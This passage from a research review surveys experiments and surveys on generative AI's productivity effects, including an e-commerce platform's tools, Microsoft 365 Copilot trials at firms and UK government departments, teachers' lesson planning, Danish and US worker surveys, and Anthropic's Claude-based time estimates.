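| Titles of Google advertisements | Titles written by sellers | 1.2 million products | Sales −4.5% (−12% to +3%) |
| Contesting chargebacks (payments that buyers ask their bank to reverse) | Outsourced workers | About 30,000 customers | Success rate +15% |
| Translation in live chats | Agents in the Philippines writing in English | About 200,000 customers | Satisfaction +5.2% |

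Only the first three increases in sales are statistically significant. The last two results come from the platform's own analysts, who did not report how uncertain these estimates are. Even with millions of customers, the sales estimates are imprecise because very few people buy anything during an experiment. Only 0.16% of those who received a marketing message made a purchase that day.

Sales rose mainly because a larger share of customers bought something, about 7.3% with the chatbot compared with 6.0% without it. The average buyer did not spend noticeably more. Customers did not return more products or give worse ratings, so there is no sign that the chatbot led them to buy things they regretted.

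### Why the effects differ inside one firm

All seven experiments took place in the same company, and the same technical team built the tools, so differences between firms can't explain why the effects varied. Fang and colleagues think the effects depended mainly on what the AI replaced.

The chatbot's 16.3% gain in sales measures the effect of answering customers compared with ignoring them. The platform reserved its human agents for problems after a purchase, so customers in the control group who asked about a product got no answer. Fang and colleagues also compared the chatbot with human agents, and found that it raised sales by only 3.7%, with an interval from a loss of about 6% to a gain of about 14%. The difference between the two comparisons suggests that human agents alone raised sales by about 12% over no service.

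The chatbot raised sales most when human agents took over the questions it couldn't resolve. Sales were then 25% higher than with no service and 11.5% higher than with human agents alone, though the second difference could be due to chance (p < 0.1). For a shop that already answers customers' questions, 11.5% or 3.7% is a better estimate of the gain than 16.3%.

The same pattern appears within the product description experiment. Nearly half of the products that the platform sells itself had little or no descriptive text, because Chinese suppliers mostly present their products in pictures. AI text raised sales by 6.5% among products with English descriptions of fewer than 50 words, compared with an average of 2.1%. Products with longer descriptions showed no significant increase, so the effect on them was probably below the average.

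The platform tested the search tool on queries in Arabic, Japanese and Polish, which its older system had translated without working out what the customer meant. Customers with the new tool looked at slightly fewer products before they clicked or bought, which suggests that the results matched their queries better.

For marketing messages, part of the explanation is that only about 40% of the customers in the AI group received AI messages, so 1.6% is an effect of access. Dividing it by 0.4 gives about 4% for those who received them, but this figure is just as uncertain. The AI wrote 2.7 million different messages, compared with about 2,000 from the staff. The share of customers who bought something rose by 3%, which is statistically significant, unlike the increase in sales.

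The advertising titles may have failed because the platform had not trained the model for this job. Sellers fill their titles with popular search terms, and the AI removed some of these. For one pair of sunglasses, it cut "2024 New Arrival" from the start of the title, where shoppers are most likely to see it. Advertisements with AI titles got fewer views and clicks. Google's system may also have ranked them lower, but Fang and colleagues could not test this.

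Managers chose the seven uses because they looked promising, so the results don't show what AI would add in an average part of the business. Fang and colleagues estimate that four of the uses together add about $5 in sales per customer each year. This assumes that the effects last, that they add up, and that a typical customer contacts the chatbot every two months, which seems frequent. The estimate leaves out the cost of building and running the tools. One of the researchers worked for the platform and two others consulted for it.

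### Advertisements made with a person or an AI

Ju and Aral (2025), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, studied the production of whole advertisements, with text and an image. In October 2024, 2,310 Americans recruited online spent up to 40 minutes making advertisements for a think tank's annual report. The researchers randomly paired each participant with another person or with an AI agent that ran on GPT-4o. The agent could chat, write and edit text, choose pictures and generate new ones with DALL-E 3, an image model. Participants weren't told which kind of partner they had until afterwards, but almost everyone with an AI partner guessed correctly.

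Ju and Aral analyzed 2,234 participants, excluding sessions in which one of the two people had dropped out. Participants with an AI partner submitted about 5.8 advertisements each, 50% more than the 3.8 per person in human pairs. A human pair produced more in total, about 7.7, but used two people's time.

Nobody in the experiment worked alone, so this result does not mean that AI makes someone 50% more productive. In human pairs, the partners had to agree on a text and a picture, and both had to confirm each advertisement before submitting it. A person working alone would also have avoided these delays, and might have made as many advertisements as a person with the AI. Participants paired with the AI sent 56% more messages than those paired with a person, but a larger share of the messages were about the task, so they seem to have spent less effort on being sociable. They also made 73% fewer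 edits to the text themselves.

A separate group of 1,168 people rated the advertisements from 1 to 7. Text made with the AI scored 0.32 points higher, while images scored 0.14 points lower. Ju and Aral think the agent wrote well but was bad at judging which pictures would appeal to people. Image models have improved much since 2024, so the lower image score may no longer apply. The texts made with the AI were also more alike, as the consultants' answers had been in the shoe exercise.

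Ju and Aral ran about 2,000 of the advertisements on the social network X in January and February 2025 to see how real customers would respond. People saw them 4.9 million times and clicked 7,546 times, or about 0.15% of the time. The odds of a click were about 1% lower for advertisements made with the AI, with an interval from 6% lower to 4% higher. The cost per click averaged $7.53 and did not differ clearly either.

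Ju and Aral argue that there was a real benefit despite this result. Advertisements got about 3.5% more clicks for each extra point in their text rating. The AI raised text ratings by about a third of a point, which should have raised the click rate by about 1%. But the experiment didn't randomize text quality, so advertisements with better text may also have been better in other ways. Worse images don't seem to have cancelled out the benefit, since image ratings had almost no relation to the click rate. A 1% gain is too small for this experiment to detect, and a reliable test would need roughly 50 times as many clicks.

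## Office workers and teachers

Managers, civil servants and many other office workers spend much of the day on email, meetings and documents. This work seldom produces a sale or anything else researchers can count, so studies of it mostly measure time. Several tested Microsoft 365 Copilot, which adds a language model to Outlook (email), Teams (video meetings), Word and other Microsoft programs. It can summarize a chain of emails, draft a reply, answer questions about a meeting from the transcript or write a first draft of a document. It is a different product from GitHub Copilot.

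### Copilot at 66 firms

The best evidence comes from *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), a field experiment with 7,137 workers at 66 large firms between September 2023 and October 2024. Half of the workers, chosen at random within each firm, got a Copilot licence for six months. Firms could buy at most 300 licences at the time, so most of these workers' colleagues had none. The results are based on logs from Microsoft's programs, not on workers' impressions of their own speed. The logs record when someone opens an email or joins a meeting, but not what it is about.

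About 90% of the workers with a licence used Copilot at least once, but on average they used it in only 41% of the weeks. Weekly use peaked at 55% of workers when they first got access and settled at around 37% in the last two months. At one firm the average worker used it in 6% of the weeks, and at another in 75%. Workers' firms predicted their use better than their earlier habits with email, meetings and documents did. Training or management may explain this, but Dillon and colleagues had no data on either.

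The weekly changes were as follows. The Word and document figures cover only people who regularly used Word before the trial. Regular Copilot users are those who used it in at least half of the weeks.

| | Average before the trial | Effect of access | Effect on regular Copilot users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time on email | 11.7 hours | −1.3 hours | −3.6 hours |
| Time on email outside working hours | 2.2 hours | −0.3 hours | −0.8 hours |
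| Email conversations replied to | 13.6 | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| Time in Teams meetings | 5.2 hours | +0.1 hours | +0.2 hours |
| Time in Word | 1.6 hours | +0.1 hours | +0.2 hours |
| Documents completed | 0.76 | +0.03 | +0.07 |

Only the reductions in email time are statistically significant. Workers with a licence spent 11% less time on email (95% confidence interval for the reduction roughly 0.9 to 1.7 hours a week), but replied to about as many conversations, and about as quickly, as workers without one. They seem to have done the same email work in less time.

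### How large the email saving is

The figure of 3.6 hours, or 31%, is probably too high. The researchers essentially divided the effect of access by the difference in regular use between the two groups, which the table implies was about 36 percentage points (1.29/3.56). This assumes that Copilot saved no time for people who used it in fewer than half of the weeks. Someone who used it in a third of the weeks probably saved some time too, and that time is counted as if regular users had saved it.

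A 2026 revision of the paper seems to have moved away from this definition. Collab365 Spaces' *Study finds Copilot users spend about two fewer hours a week* reports that the revised saving is about two hours a week, or 17%, for the 80% of licence holders who used Copilot in the second half of the trial. The effect of access hardly changed, at about 1.4 hours, or 12%.

The logs can also overstate time spent on email, because they count it as one continuous session until 15 minutes pass without the worker opening another message. Someone who writes a report all afternoon and checks the inbox every ten minutes would appear to spend the whole afternoon on email. Workers with Copilot grouped their email into fewer sessions, and their time in blocks of at least 30 minutes without email rose by 1.4 hours a week, about as much as their email time fell. Some of the measured saving may therefore come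 from fewer interruptions rather than faster reading and writing. Many workers would welcome fewer interruptions, but the time freed up would then be less than 1.3 hours.

*Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), a companion report by Dillon, Jaffe, Peng and Cambon, gives a much smaller figure from the same experiment. Among more than 6,000 workers at 56 firms, those who used Copilot spent half an hour less each week reading email. This figure leaves out writing, so the two results may be compatible, but an employer would value a licence very differently depending on which one they saw.

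Even the full 1.3 hours is about 3% of a 40-hour week, and the logs don't show how people used that time or whether their emails got better or worse. Three of the four researchers worked for Microsoft, which makes Copilot. Dillon and colleagues state that the company reviewed the paper for privacy but that they, as researchers, had full discretion over the results.

### Habits that need colleagues to change

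Workers used Copilot in Teams more than in any other program, but having access to it didn't reduce the time they spent in meetings. The estimate is precise enough to rule out a saving of more than about a minute a week.

Dillon and colleagues explain this by distinguishing habits that a worker can change alone from those that require colleagues to change too. Anyone can decide to read summaries of long email chains, but a team has to agree to shorten or cancel its weekly meeting. The typical worker in the trial had only one close colleague with Copilot, so most teams had little reason to reconsider their meetings. Becoming the main author of more documents would also require agreement about who does what, and the number of documents people completed did not clearly change.

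Some details support this explanation. People can decide on their own to arrive late at a meeting or leave early. Those without a Copilot licence did so in 31% of meetings, and those with one did so half a percentage point more often. At firms where few people used Copilot, users were especially likely to use it for email. At firms with more users, a larger share used it in Teams, perhaps because its meeting features are more useful when several colleagues have them.

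Dillon and colleagues also considered whether Copilot might have made meetings more useful, leading people to hold more of them and offsetting any time saved. If so, the kinds of meetings people attended should have changed, but there was little sign of this.

Regular users of Copilot finished documents with several authors about three days sooner, a 25% reduction from the usual 12 days, but they finished documents they wrote alone no faster. One might expect the opposite if coordination were the main obstacle. Dillon and colleagues suggest that Copilot helps people keep track of their co-authors' edits and outstanding tasks, which each author can do alone. The study also measured the days from a document's creation to its completion, not hours of work, so a faster reply from one author could shorten that time a lot without saving anyone much effort.

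To test the explanation more directly, the researchers compared workers who had many close colleagues with Copilot with workers who had few. They found no clear difference in meetings or any other outcome. But even in the group with more access, an average of only 37% of close colleagues had a licence, which may be too few to change how a team works. A trial that gave Copilot to some whole departments and not to others would be a better test.

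### The British government's trials

The British government tried Copilot on a larger scale but without a control group. From 30 September to 31 December 2024, 20,000 staff at 12 organisations had licences. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) reports that they saved an average of 26 minutes a day, which would add up to 13 working days a year.

This figure comes from a survey near the end of the trial. The Government Digital Service asked users to estimate how much time Copilot saved them each day by choosing a range, from "none or less than 5 minutes" to "more than an hour". It then averaged the midpoints of the chosen ranges, counting the top one as 60 minutes. More than a third of respondents chose a range above half an hour, and 17% noticed no clear saving.

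The civil servants estimated their own time savings, and nobody measured how long their tasks took. Developers in METR's first trial were wrong about whether AI made them faster at all. Estimating the time saved over a whole day is harder, because it means adding up many small tasks, and people can easily forget the time they spend correcting drafts or doing tasks they wouldn't have bothered with before.

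The people who answered were also unusually keen users. Only 7,115 of the 20,000 replied, and 2% of them had never used Copilot, whereas about 20% of licence holders had not used it in the previous 30 days. If everyone who did not reply had saved no time, the average saving would fall to about 9 minutes a day, though that is an extreme assumption.

The report cautions that the savings are self-reported and that readers should consider them alongside other research. The accompanying ministerial statement, UK Parliament's *AI in Government* (2025), called the methodology robust.

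The British figure of 26 minutes a day could still be right. It comes to about 2.2 hours a week, and the revised version of Dillon and colleagues' paper reportedly found that Copilot users saved a similar amount, two hours a week, on email. But the two totals may be similar by coincidence, because British staff reported their largest savings, 24 minutes, on drafting documents, and the field experiment found no clear reduction in the time spent on that.

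### A department that looked for higher productivity

The Department for Business and Trade, one of the 12 organisations, also ran its own evaluation, which was less favourable. *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) found small time savings on most tasks but no evidence that these had made staff more productive.

The department gave about 70% of its 1,000 Copilot licences to volunteers and 30% to randomly selected staff. It asked them to keep a diary for one week in November 2024, recording how long each task took with Copilot and how long they thought it would have taken without. The department analysed diaries from 300 people, covering 1,424 tasks, most often summarizing a meeting or writing an email. The times without Copilot were guesses, and 82% of the 300 people were volunteers.

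The diaries did record wasted time, which a single estimate of minutes saved can miss. The department counted time as lost if someone did not use Copilot's output or did the task only because they had Copilot. For example, ten minutes spent making a picture for a presentation that didn't need one counted as minus ten minutes. Generating images and scheduling meetings took longer with Copilot overall. Computing's *UK government trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot reveals no clear productivity boost* reports that people made slides more than seven minutes faster on average with Copilot, but the slides were worse and needed correcting.

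Usage data suggest that a typical licence holder in this department did not save 26 minutes a day. Staff used Copilot an average of 72 times each over 63 working days, or just over once a day. To reach 26 minutes a day, each use would have had to save about 23 minutes. A good summary of a missed meeting might save that much, but a draft email seldom would. In the cross-government survey, by contrast, 39% of respondents said they used Copilot several times a day.

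The department's failure to find higher productivity is weak evidence that there was none. It interviewed six colleagues without licences, who had not noticed any improvement in the people around them, but they would hardly notice if someone gained a few minutes a day. The department also watched people do set tasks, and an analyst scored the results without knowing who had used Copilot. This is a better method than asking for estimates, but only six people with Copilot and five without took part, so only a very large difference could have been distinguished from chance.

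The two reports therefore conflict less than their headlines suggest. They cover the same product in the same months, and users in both said it saved them time. The Government Digital Service reported those savings as its main result, whereas the Department for Business and Trade also looked for a change in the work, which it had little chance of detecting.

A third evaluation, the Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (January 2026), covers 3,549 staff from October 2024 to March 2025 and draws on 1,716 user responses and a separate comparison survey. Staff saved an average of 19 minutes a day, and 73% reported better work (Markson, *Copilot trial*, 2026). The participants worked in central offices, so the trial provides little evidence about frontline staff.

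However, the department did not allocate licences at random and had no data from before the trial, according to Technology Record's *UK government trial finds Microsoft 365 Copilot boosts job satisfaction* (2026). Some of the 19 minutes may therefore reflect existing differences between staff who got a licence and those who did not.

### Lesson planning in English schools

Teachers also write many documents, including lesson plans, worksheets and quizzes. The Education Endowment Foundation's *Teachers using ChatGPT alongside a guide to support them* reports a randomized controlled trial with 259 science teachers at 68 secondary schools in England. In 34 of the schools, 129 teachers used ChatGPT to prepare lessons for Years 7 and 8 (pupils aged 11 to 13) and received an online guide to using it well. The trial ran for ten weeks in the summer term of 2024 (Roy, Poet and colleagues, 2024, *ChatGPT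 in lesson preparation*), so it tested ChatGPT as it was then.

The evaluators randomized schools rather than individual teachers, which keeps colleagues who share worksheets in the same group. But teachers at the same school tend to resemble each other, so 259 teachers in 68 schools provide less information than 259 teachers randomized individually.

Teachers with ChatGPT spent 31% less time planning these lessons, a saving of 25.3 minutes a week, according to TeachingTimes' *ChatGPT In Lesson Preparation*. The other teachers therefore spent about 82 minutes a week (25.3/0.31). The saving was largest in weeks 6 to 10, perhaps because the teachers with ChatGPT had become better at using it.

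The evaluation included a blind rating of lesson materials, and Tes' *EEF* (2024) reports that teachers saved time without a loss of quality. This makes it less likely that they simply used ChatGPT's first answer unchanged, as many participants did in Noy and Zhang's trial. But the main outcome was workload, and pupils may not learn as much even when the materials are good. A teacher who has written a worksheet may also know better where a class will get stuck.

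The comparison teachers agreed not to use any generative AI, though many teachers elsewhere were already using it. Poet and Aston, in *Teachers’ use of ChatGPT in lesson preparation can save time*, cite a survey in which 57% of teachers had used at least one AI tool for school work. In a school where half the staff already plan lessons with a chatbot, officially introducing one would save less than 31% of planning time. The trial also can't separate the effect of ChatGPT from that of the guide.

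The 25.3 minutes saved is only about 0.8% of a 50-hour week, or 1.1% of a 40-hour week. But the trial covered only two year groups, and most science teachers also plan lessons for older pupils. A teacher who spends five hours a week planning for all classes and saves 31% of that time would save 93 minutes, or about 3% of a 50-hour week. The percentage may not be the same for older classes, because their lessons have to follow a particular exam syllabus and mistakes in the science may be harder to spot.

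## Occupations compared in Denmark and the United States

Science teachers in England saved 31% of their planning time, and support agents resolved 15% more issues per hour. These figures don't show which profession gained more, because planning is a much smaller part of a teacher's job than answering customers is of a support agent's. Ranking occupations requires using the same measure for all of them. Studies that do this cover many more jobs than any trial, but they rely mostly on people's own estimates.

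### Time saved in 11 Danish occupations

For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) asked Danish workers in late 2024 how they used chatbots, mainly ChatGPT. They invited 115,000 people and received about 25,000 complete responses from 7,000 workplaces. The respondents were accountants, customer support specialists, financial advisors, human resources staff, IT support specialists, journalists, legal professionals, marketers, office clerks, software developers and teachers. Humlum and Vestergaard chose these occupations because each includes at least one task that earlier research had rated as suited to chatbots. They also linked the responses to official records of respondents' pay and working hours.

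Fewer than a quarter of those invited replied, and keen users may have been more likely to reply. To check, the researchers randomly varied the reward for taking part and found no sign that people's willingness to answer affected the results.

Users reported saving an average of 25 minutes on days when they used a chatbot. Given how often they used one, this comes to 2.8% of their working hours, or a little over an hour in a 40-hour week. British civil servants reported saving a similar 26 minutes with Copilot, but that was an average across all working days.

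Chatbot users in marketing, human resources, software development and customer and IT support reported the largest time savings, while teachers, accountants and financial advisors reported about half as much. Marketers and software developers whose employers encouraged chatbot use saved about the same share of their hours (6.8% for marketers), while teachers in schools that did not encourage it saved only 0.6%. That gap between marketers and teachers partly reflects the employers' policies, so it overstates the difference between the occupations. Among users, 70% of marketers said that chatbots improved their work, compared with 32% of teachers.

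These averages leave out people who never used a chatbot at work. About 43% of workers had an employer who encouraged chatbot use, and roughly 83% of them had used one, compared with 47% of the rest. This implies that about 60% of all workers in these occupations had used a chatbot, so the average saving across users and non-users would be about 1.7% of working hours.

### Why the trials found larger gains

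Trials in some of the same occupations, including customer support and software development, found gains of 15% or more. Humlum and Vestergaard think their figure is lower partly because researchers have mostly run trials in the occupations where chatbots help most, and partly because many ordinary workplaces lack the support that trial participants receive.

The survey fits both explanations, but together they account for only part of the gap. Trials have covered marketers and developers, yet even those whose employers encouraged chatbot use saved only about 7% of their time. Much of the remaining gap is probably because workers use chatbots for so little of their job. The typical user used one only every third or fourth day, and for just 5–6% of working hours on those days. Noy and Zhang's 37% saving, by contrast, was on a single writing task. If such tasks fill 7.6% of the working week,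 a 37% saving on them frees only 2.8% of the week.

This reasoning doesn't explain the gap for support agents, because the 15% gain in Brynjolfsson and colleagues' study was in the agents' total output. But those agents used an assistant trained on the company's past cases, whereas most of the Danish workers had a general or lightly customized chatbot, which may be much less useful for answering a customer.

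The Danish workers may also have misjudged how much time they saved. If they overestimated it, as the developers in METR's first trial did, the real saving is even further below the trial results. The ranking of occupations would still be correct if everyone exaggerated by the same proportion, but they may not have. A marketer who receives a finished draft in seconds may overestimate the benefit more than an accountant who has to check every figure.

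### Employer support, new tasks and pay

*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) analyzed the 2024 survey in more detail and followed workers' pay until December of that year. Where employers did nothing to support chatbots, 41% of workers had used one for work and 7% used one daily. Where employers encouraged chatbots, provided a company version and offered training, 93% had used one and 28% used one daily. In these workplaces, 19% reported saving more than an hour a day.

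Employers were not randomly assigned to offer this support, and those whose work suits chatbots may have been more likely to offer it. But the pattern remained when the researchers compared workers with similar tasks in similar firms. Encouragement was also more closely linked to reported time savings than training or a company chatbot was. Some of the training may have been meant to prevent misuse rather than to make people faster.

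Chatbots also created entirely new tasks. About 8% of users whose employers offered no support had taken on such tasks, compared with about 17% of users whose employers did. Around 42% of the new tasks involved producing content or ideas, 35% checking the AI's output or dealing with ethics and compliance, and 26% fitting the tools into existing work. For example, lawyers wrote rules for using AI, and developers adjusted their coding assistants.

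One in ten teachers who had never used a chatbot for work reported extra work because of AI, mostly from monitoring and responding to pupils' use of it. The 2.8% average time saving covers only users, so it leaves out this extra work. A school could therefore lose time overall even if every teacher who used a chatbot saved some.

Humlum and Vestergaard compared how earnings changed after ChatGPT's release for people who adopted chatbots and similar people who did not. They found no effect on earnings or recorded hours and could rule out average effects larger than 2%. The 2025 version of the paper gave a tighter limit of 1%, using records up to June 2024. The result was the same for daily users and for people who reported large time savings.

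The time savings could still have been real, because employers seldom pass the full value of higher productivity on to workers. Humlum and Vestergaard cite a Swedish study by Neele Balke and Thibaut Lamadon (2022), in which 26% of a change in a worker's own productivity showed up in pay. At that rate, a 2.8% gain would raise pay by about 0.7%, which is too little for this comparison to detect.

Productivity could also have risen while working hours stayed the same. Most users (85%) said they spent the time they saved on other tasks, and fewer than 10% said they took more breaks or leisure. If so, they should have produced more, but the researchers could not check this because they had no data on firms' revenue after 2022.

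Chatbot users were more likely than non-users to change occupation after ChatGPT's release, and the earnings of users who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed people. Chatbots may have helped these users do unfamiliar work, but ambitious people may also be more likely both to try new tools and to look for better jobs.

### Who uses AI in the United States

American workers have reported similar time savings. In an earlier national survey, Bick, Blandin and Deming found that the time people saved with generative AI came to 1.4% of all working hours. Among users alone, the figure was 5.4%, according to Humlum and Vestergaard.

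Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, have since measured generative AI use by occupation and task. They surveyed nearly 14,000 workers in four rounds between August 2025 and May 2026. Each worker saw the ten most important tasks for their occupation in O*NET, a US government database of jobs, and marked which ones they did and which they regularly used generative AI for.

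*What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), a Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis column about survey results, reports that 45% of US workers used generative AI for their job by May 2026, up from 33% in August 2024. More than 80% of occupations had at least a fifth of their workers using it, but only 40% had at least half. Use was lower for individual tasks. In fewer than 3% of tasks, a majority of the people who did the task used generative AI for it, and the share did not exceed 70% for any task.

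AI use was most common among computing and professional workers, including software developers (79%), public relations specialists (80%) and personal financial advisors (80%). It was least common among workers in physical and face-to-face jobs, such as janitors (14%), fast food workers (11%) and practical nurses (10%). The most common uses included reading documents for technical information (61% of those who did this task) and preparing research reports (61%). No one reported using AI to drive a truck or collect specimens from patients.

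High use does not necessarily mean a large gain. Financial advisors are among the most frequent users in the American survey but reported some of the smaller time savings in the Danish one, although the surveys differ in country and date. Bick and colleagues express the total gain in productivity as

gain = sum over all tasks of (share of work × share of workers using AI × gain when they use it)

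Suppose writing reports takes up 10% of all work, half of the people doing it use AI, and they produce 40% more as a result. Using AI to write reports then adds 0.10 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 2% to total productivity. The survey mainly helps estimate the first two numbers. The gain from using AI has to come from trials or from workers' own estimates, and for most tasks nobody has run a trial.

### How well exposure scores predict use

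Before these surveys, researchers often ranked occupations by exposure scores. These scores are estimates of how much AI could help with an occupation's tasks, made without observing workers. In the best-known version, by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues (2024), an occupation's score is the share of its tasks on which a language model as capable as GPT-4 could at least double a worker's productivity.

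Bick and colleagues compared six such scores with actual use. The best predictor, by Edward Felten and colleagues (2021), accounts for 53% of the differences in use between occupations. Eloundou and colleagues' scores account for 50% if the AI is assumed to be quite capable, but less than 5% if it is assumed to be capable of little. A score from 2018, designed for older forms of machine learning, accounts for less than 1%.

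The scores are much worse at predicting whether a particular person uses AI. Even a worker's exact occupation explains less than 18% of the variation in AI use between workers, and the better exposure scores explain only 8–9%.

Bick and colleagues also calculated what share of workers in each occupation would be expected to use AI, given Eloundou and colleagues' score. The following occupations are among those where the prediction was furthest off:

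| Occupation | Predicted share using AI | Actual share |
|---|---|---|
| Receptionists and information clerks | 54% | 8% |
| Medical secretaries | 61% | 17% |
| Customer service representatives | 61% | 30% |
| Chief executives | 52% | 80% |
| Special education teachers | 39% | 71% |
| Construction equipment operators | 20% | 61% |

Clerical workers often use AI less than predicted. Bick and colleagues suggest that they may have to follow fixed procedures, handle confidential records or lack the necessary technical skills. Occupations with more users than predicted tend to give people more freedom over how they work. This fits chief executives better than construction equipment operators, whose high share of users may partly be due to chance. The researchers included occupations with as few as 20 respondents, and in a sample of 20, a share of 61% has a 95% confidence interval from roughly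 40% to 80%. Selecting the occupations with the largest prediction errors also tends to select those with the least reliable data.

The low figure for customer service representatives is surprising, because there is good evidence that AI makes support agents more productive. Their employers may not have given them an AI tool, or they may not realize that they have one. Bick and colleagues' questions mention ChatGPT, Gemini and Midjourney, so someone whose support software suggests replies might answer that they don't use generative AI.

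A low rate of use also doesn't prove that an exposure score is wrong. The scores are meant to predict what AI could do, and a medical secretary who isn't allowed to put patient records into a chatbot might save a lot of time if the rules changed. But the scores depend on which AI model the researchers had in mind. Bick and colleagues cite work by Yin and colleagues (2026) in which the same method gave notably different scores with newer models.

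Differences between individuals explain more of the variation in AI use than either occupation or task. The task alone explains about 11% of the variation in whether a worker uses AI for it, but adding each person's general tendency to use AI raises this to 44%. Age, education, sex and race explain little of that tendency, but experience with AI seems to explain some. Among current users, people who had already used AI six months earlier used it for 0.4 more tasks than newer users in the same occupation, perhaps because they had learned where it helps or because they were keener from the start.

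### What executives report by sector

*Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey, run from November 2025 to January 2026, that asked 734 financial executives in the United States how AI had changed their companies' results. The researchers calculated the productivity gain by taking the percentage change in revenue that executives attributed to AI and subtracting the percentage change in employment they attributed to it. For example, if AI raised a company's revenue by 1% and reduced its staff by 0.5%, revenue per worker rose by about 1.5%.

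By this measure, AI raised productivity by an average of 0.6% in 2025. In an earlier version of the paper, published in March 2026, Baslandze and colleagues estimated the gain at about 0.8% in high-skill services, particularly finance, and 0.4% in manufacturing, construction and low-skill services. Executives expected an average gain of 1.8% in 2026, and more than 2% in finance and high-skill services.

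When the researchers asked directly about output per worker, executives reported a larger gain for 2025, 1.8%. Baslandze and colleagues think revenue takes time to catch up with improvements in the work, and point out that the gains executives reported for 2025 are close to the revenue-based gains they expected for 2026. But the 2026 figures are forecasts, so they can't confirm this explanation. Executives may have overestimated the improvement, or the time their staff saved may not have led to more sales.

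The averages are also imprecise because executives chose from ranges such as "1 to 5%". If four fifths of companies report no change and the rest choose that range, the average is 0.6%, using the range's midpoint. Such a split would be consistent with another survey, *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), in which more than 80% of firms reported no effect of AI on productivity over the previous three years.

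Sector averages are a poor guide to particular occupations, because a bank employs receptionists and guards as well as analysts. The executives also reported on AI in general, so some of the gains may come from technologies other than language models.

### Time saved in chats with Claude

Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) gives far larger figures than any of these surveys. The company had its model Claude read 100,000 conversations with users and estimate how long the tasks would have taken a competent professional without AI and how long they took the user with AI. By these estimates, the tasks would have taken about 90 minutes on average without AI, and Claude reduced that time by about 80%.

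The estimated time savings were 90% for healthcare assistance tasks and 56% for hardware problems. For some individual tasks, they ranged from 20% for checking diagnostic images to about 95% for compiling information from reports. In one extreme example, users developed teaching materials in 11 minutes that would have taken 4.5 hours. The Danish teachers' small savings are consistent with this, since a teacher may seldom develop a curriculum and spends most of the day on other work.

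Anthropic tested how well Claude estimates the time software tasks take, using 1,000 tasks for which developers had recorded their hours. Claude Sonnet 4.5's estimates had a correlation of 0.44 with the actual times, compared with 0.50 for the developers' own forecasts. This is a good result for a model given only a short description of each task. But Claude tended to overestimate short tasks, which would make AI look more useful on them than it is. The test also covered only programming, and Anthropic had no records of how long Claude's users had actually worked.

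The larger problem is that Claude has no record of what people do after the chat. At an 80% saving, a 90-minute task takes 18 minutes. If the user then spends half an hour checking and correcting the result, the total is 48 minutes and the saving falls to 47%. People also tend to use Claude for tasks they expect it to do well, so the average saving doesn't apply to all the tasks in their jobs.

Anthropic calculated that savings of this size would raise annual US labor productivity growth by 1.8 percentage points for a decade if everyone used AI for the tasks in its sample. But in the American survey, no more than 70% of workers used AI for any given task. Anthropic presents the calculation as an illustration, not a forecast, and notes that it leaves out future improvements in the models.

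Chat records are a weak basis for ranking occupations too, because they usually don't show what the user does for a living. Bick and colleagues give the example of an economics professor who asks for help analyzing data. In O*NET this is part of researching a topic, but a program working only from the chat may classify it as data analysis, which O*NET assigns to other occupations. The professor's time saving would then count towards the wrong occupation.

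## What separates the jobs that gain from those that do not

Occupation does not reliably predict who gains from a language model. The table below shows both gains and losses for consultants, and the same is true for developers.

| Workers and task | Tool and year | Design | Outcome | Average effect | Who or what gained or lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office professionals, short texts | ChatGPT (GPT-3.5), 2023 | Randomized trial, set exercises | Time; grade | −37%; +0.4 standard deviations | Weaker writers' grades rose most |
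| Support agents, business software | Assistant built on GPT-3, 2020–21 | Staggered rollout | Issues resolved per hour | +15% | Lowest fifth +36%, top fifth no clear change |
| Support agents, Taobao | Assistant built on Qwen, 2024 | Field experiment | Chat length | −1.1% | Lowest-rated fifth gained, top fifth's ratings fell |
| Consultants, new shoe | GPT-4, 2023 | Randomized trial, set exercise | Grade | +32% | Both halves gained, the weaker half more |
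| Consultants, choice of brand | GPT-4, 2023 | Randomized trial, set exercise | Correct recommendations | −19 points | Trained users did worst, possibly by chance |
| Consultants, programming | GPT-4, 2024 | Randomized trial, set exercise | Score | +49 points | Most had little or no coding experience |
| Developers at three companies | Early coding assistant, published 2026 | Field experiments | Completed tasks | +26% among users | Less experienced developers gained more |
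| Developers on projects they knew well | Mostly Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, 2025 | Field experiment | Time | +19% (slower) | Largest losses on familiar tasks |
| Developers at 718 firms | Coding agents, to March 2026 | Staggered rollout | Pull requests; completed issues | +23%; no detectable rise | More code, no clear rise in finished work |
| Law students, four assignments | GPT-4, 2023 | Randomized trial, set exercises | Time | −12% to −32% | Weaker students' grades rose most on two assignments |
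| Law students, debt cases | Assistant built on GPT-4.1, published 2026 | Randomized trial, real files | Time; accuracy | −26%; +6 points | Largest saving on finding a single fact |
| Doctors, diagnosis | GPT-4, published 2024 | Randomized trial, written cases | Score | +2 points, possibly chance | No clear difference between doctors |
| Clinical officers in Nairobi | Assistant built on GPT-4o, 2025 | Field experiment | Treatment errors | −13% | Fewer errors, but longer visits |
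| Small business owners in Kenya | GPT-4 over WhatsApp, 2023 | Field experiment | Revenue and profit | No detectable effect | Weaker half lost, stronger half may have gained |
| Office workers at 66 firms | Microsoft 365 Copilot, 2023–24 | Field experiment | Time on email; time in meetings | −11%; no change | Regular users saved the most email time |
| Science teachers | ChatGPT, 2024 | Randomized trial | Planning time | −31% | Larger savings in later weeks |

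The table can help test explanations for why some jobs gain more than others, since a good explanation should at least predict which groups gain and which do not. It can't be used to rank the professions, because the outcomes differ and some figures are effects of using a model while others are effects of having access to one. Five explanations are plausible, but each fails in at least one case.

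### Five explanations

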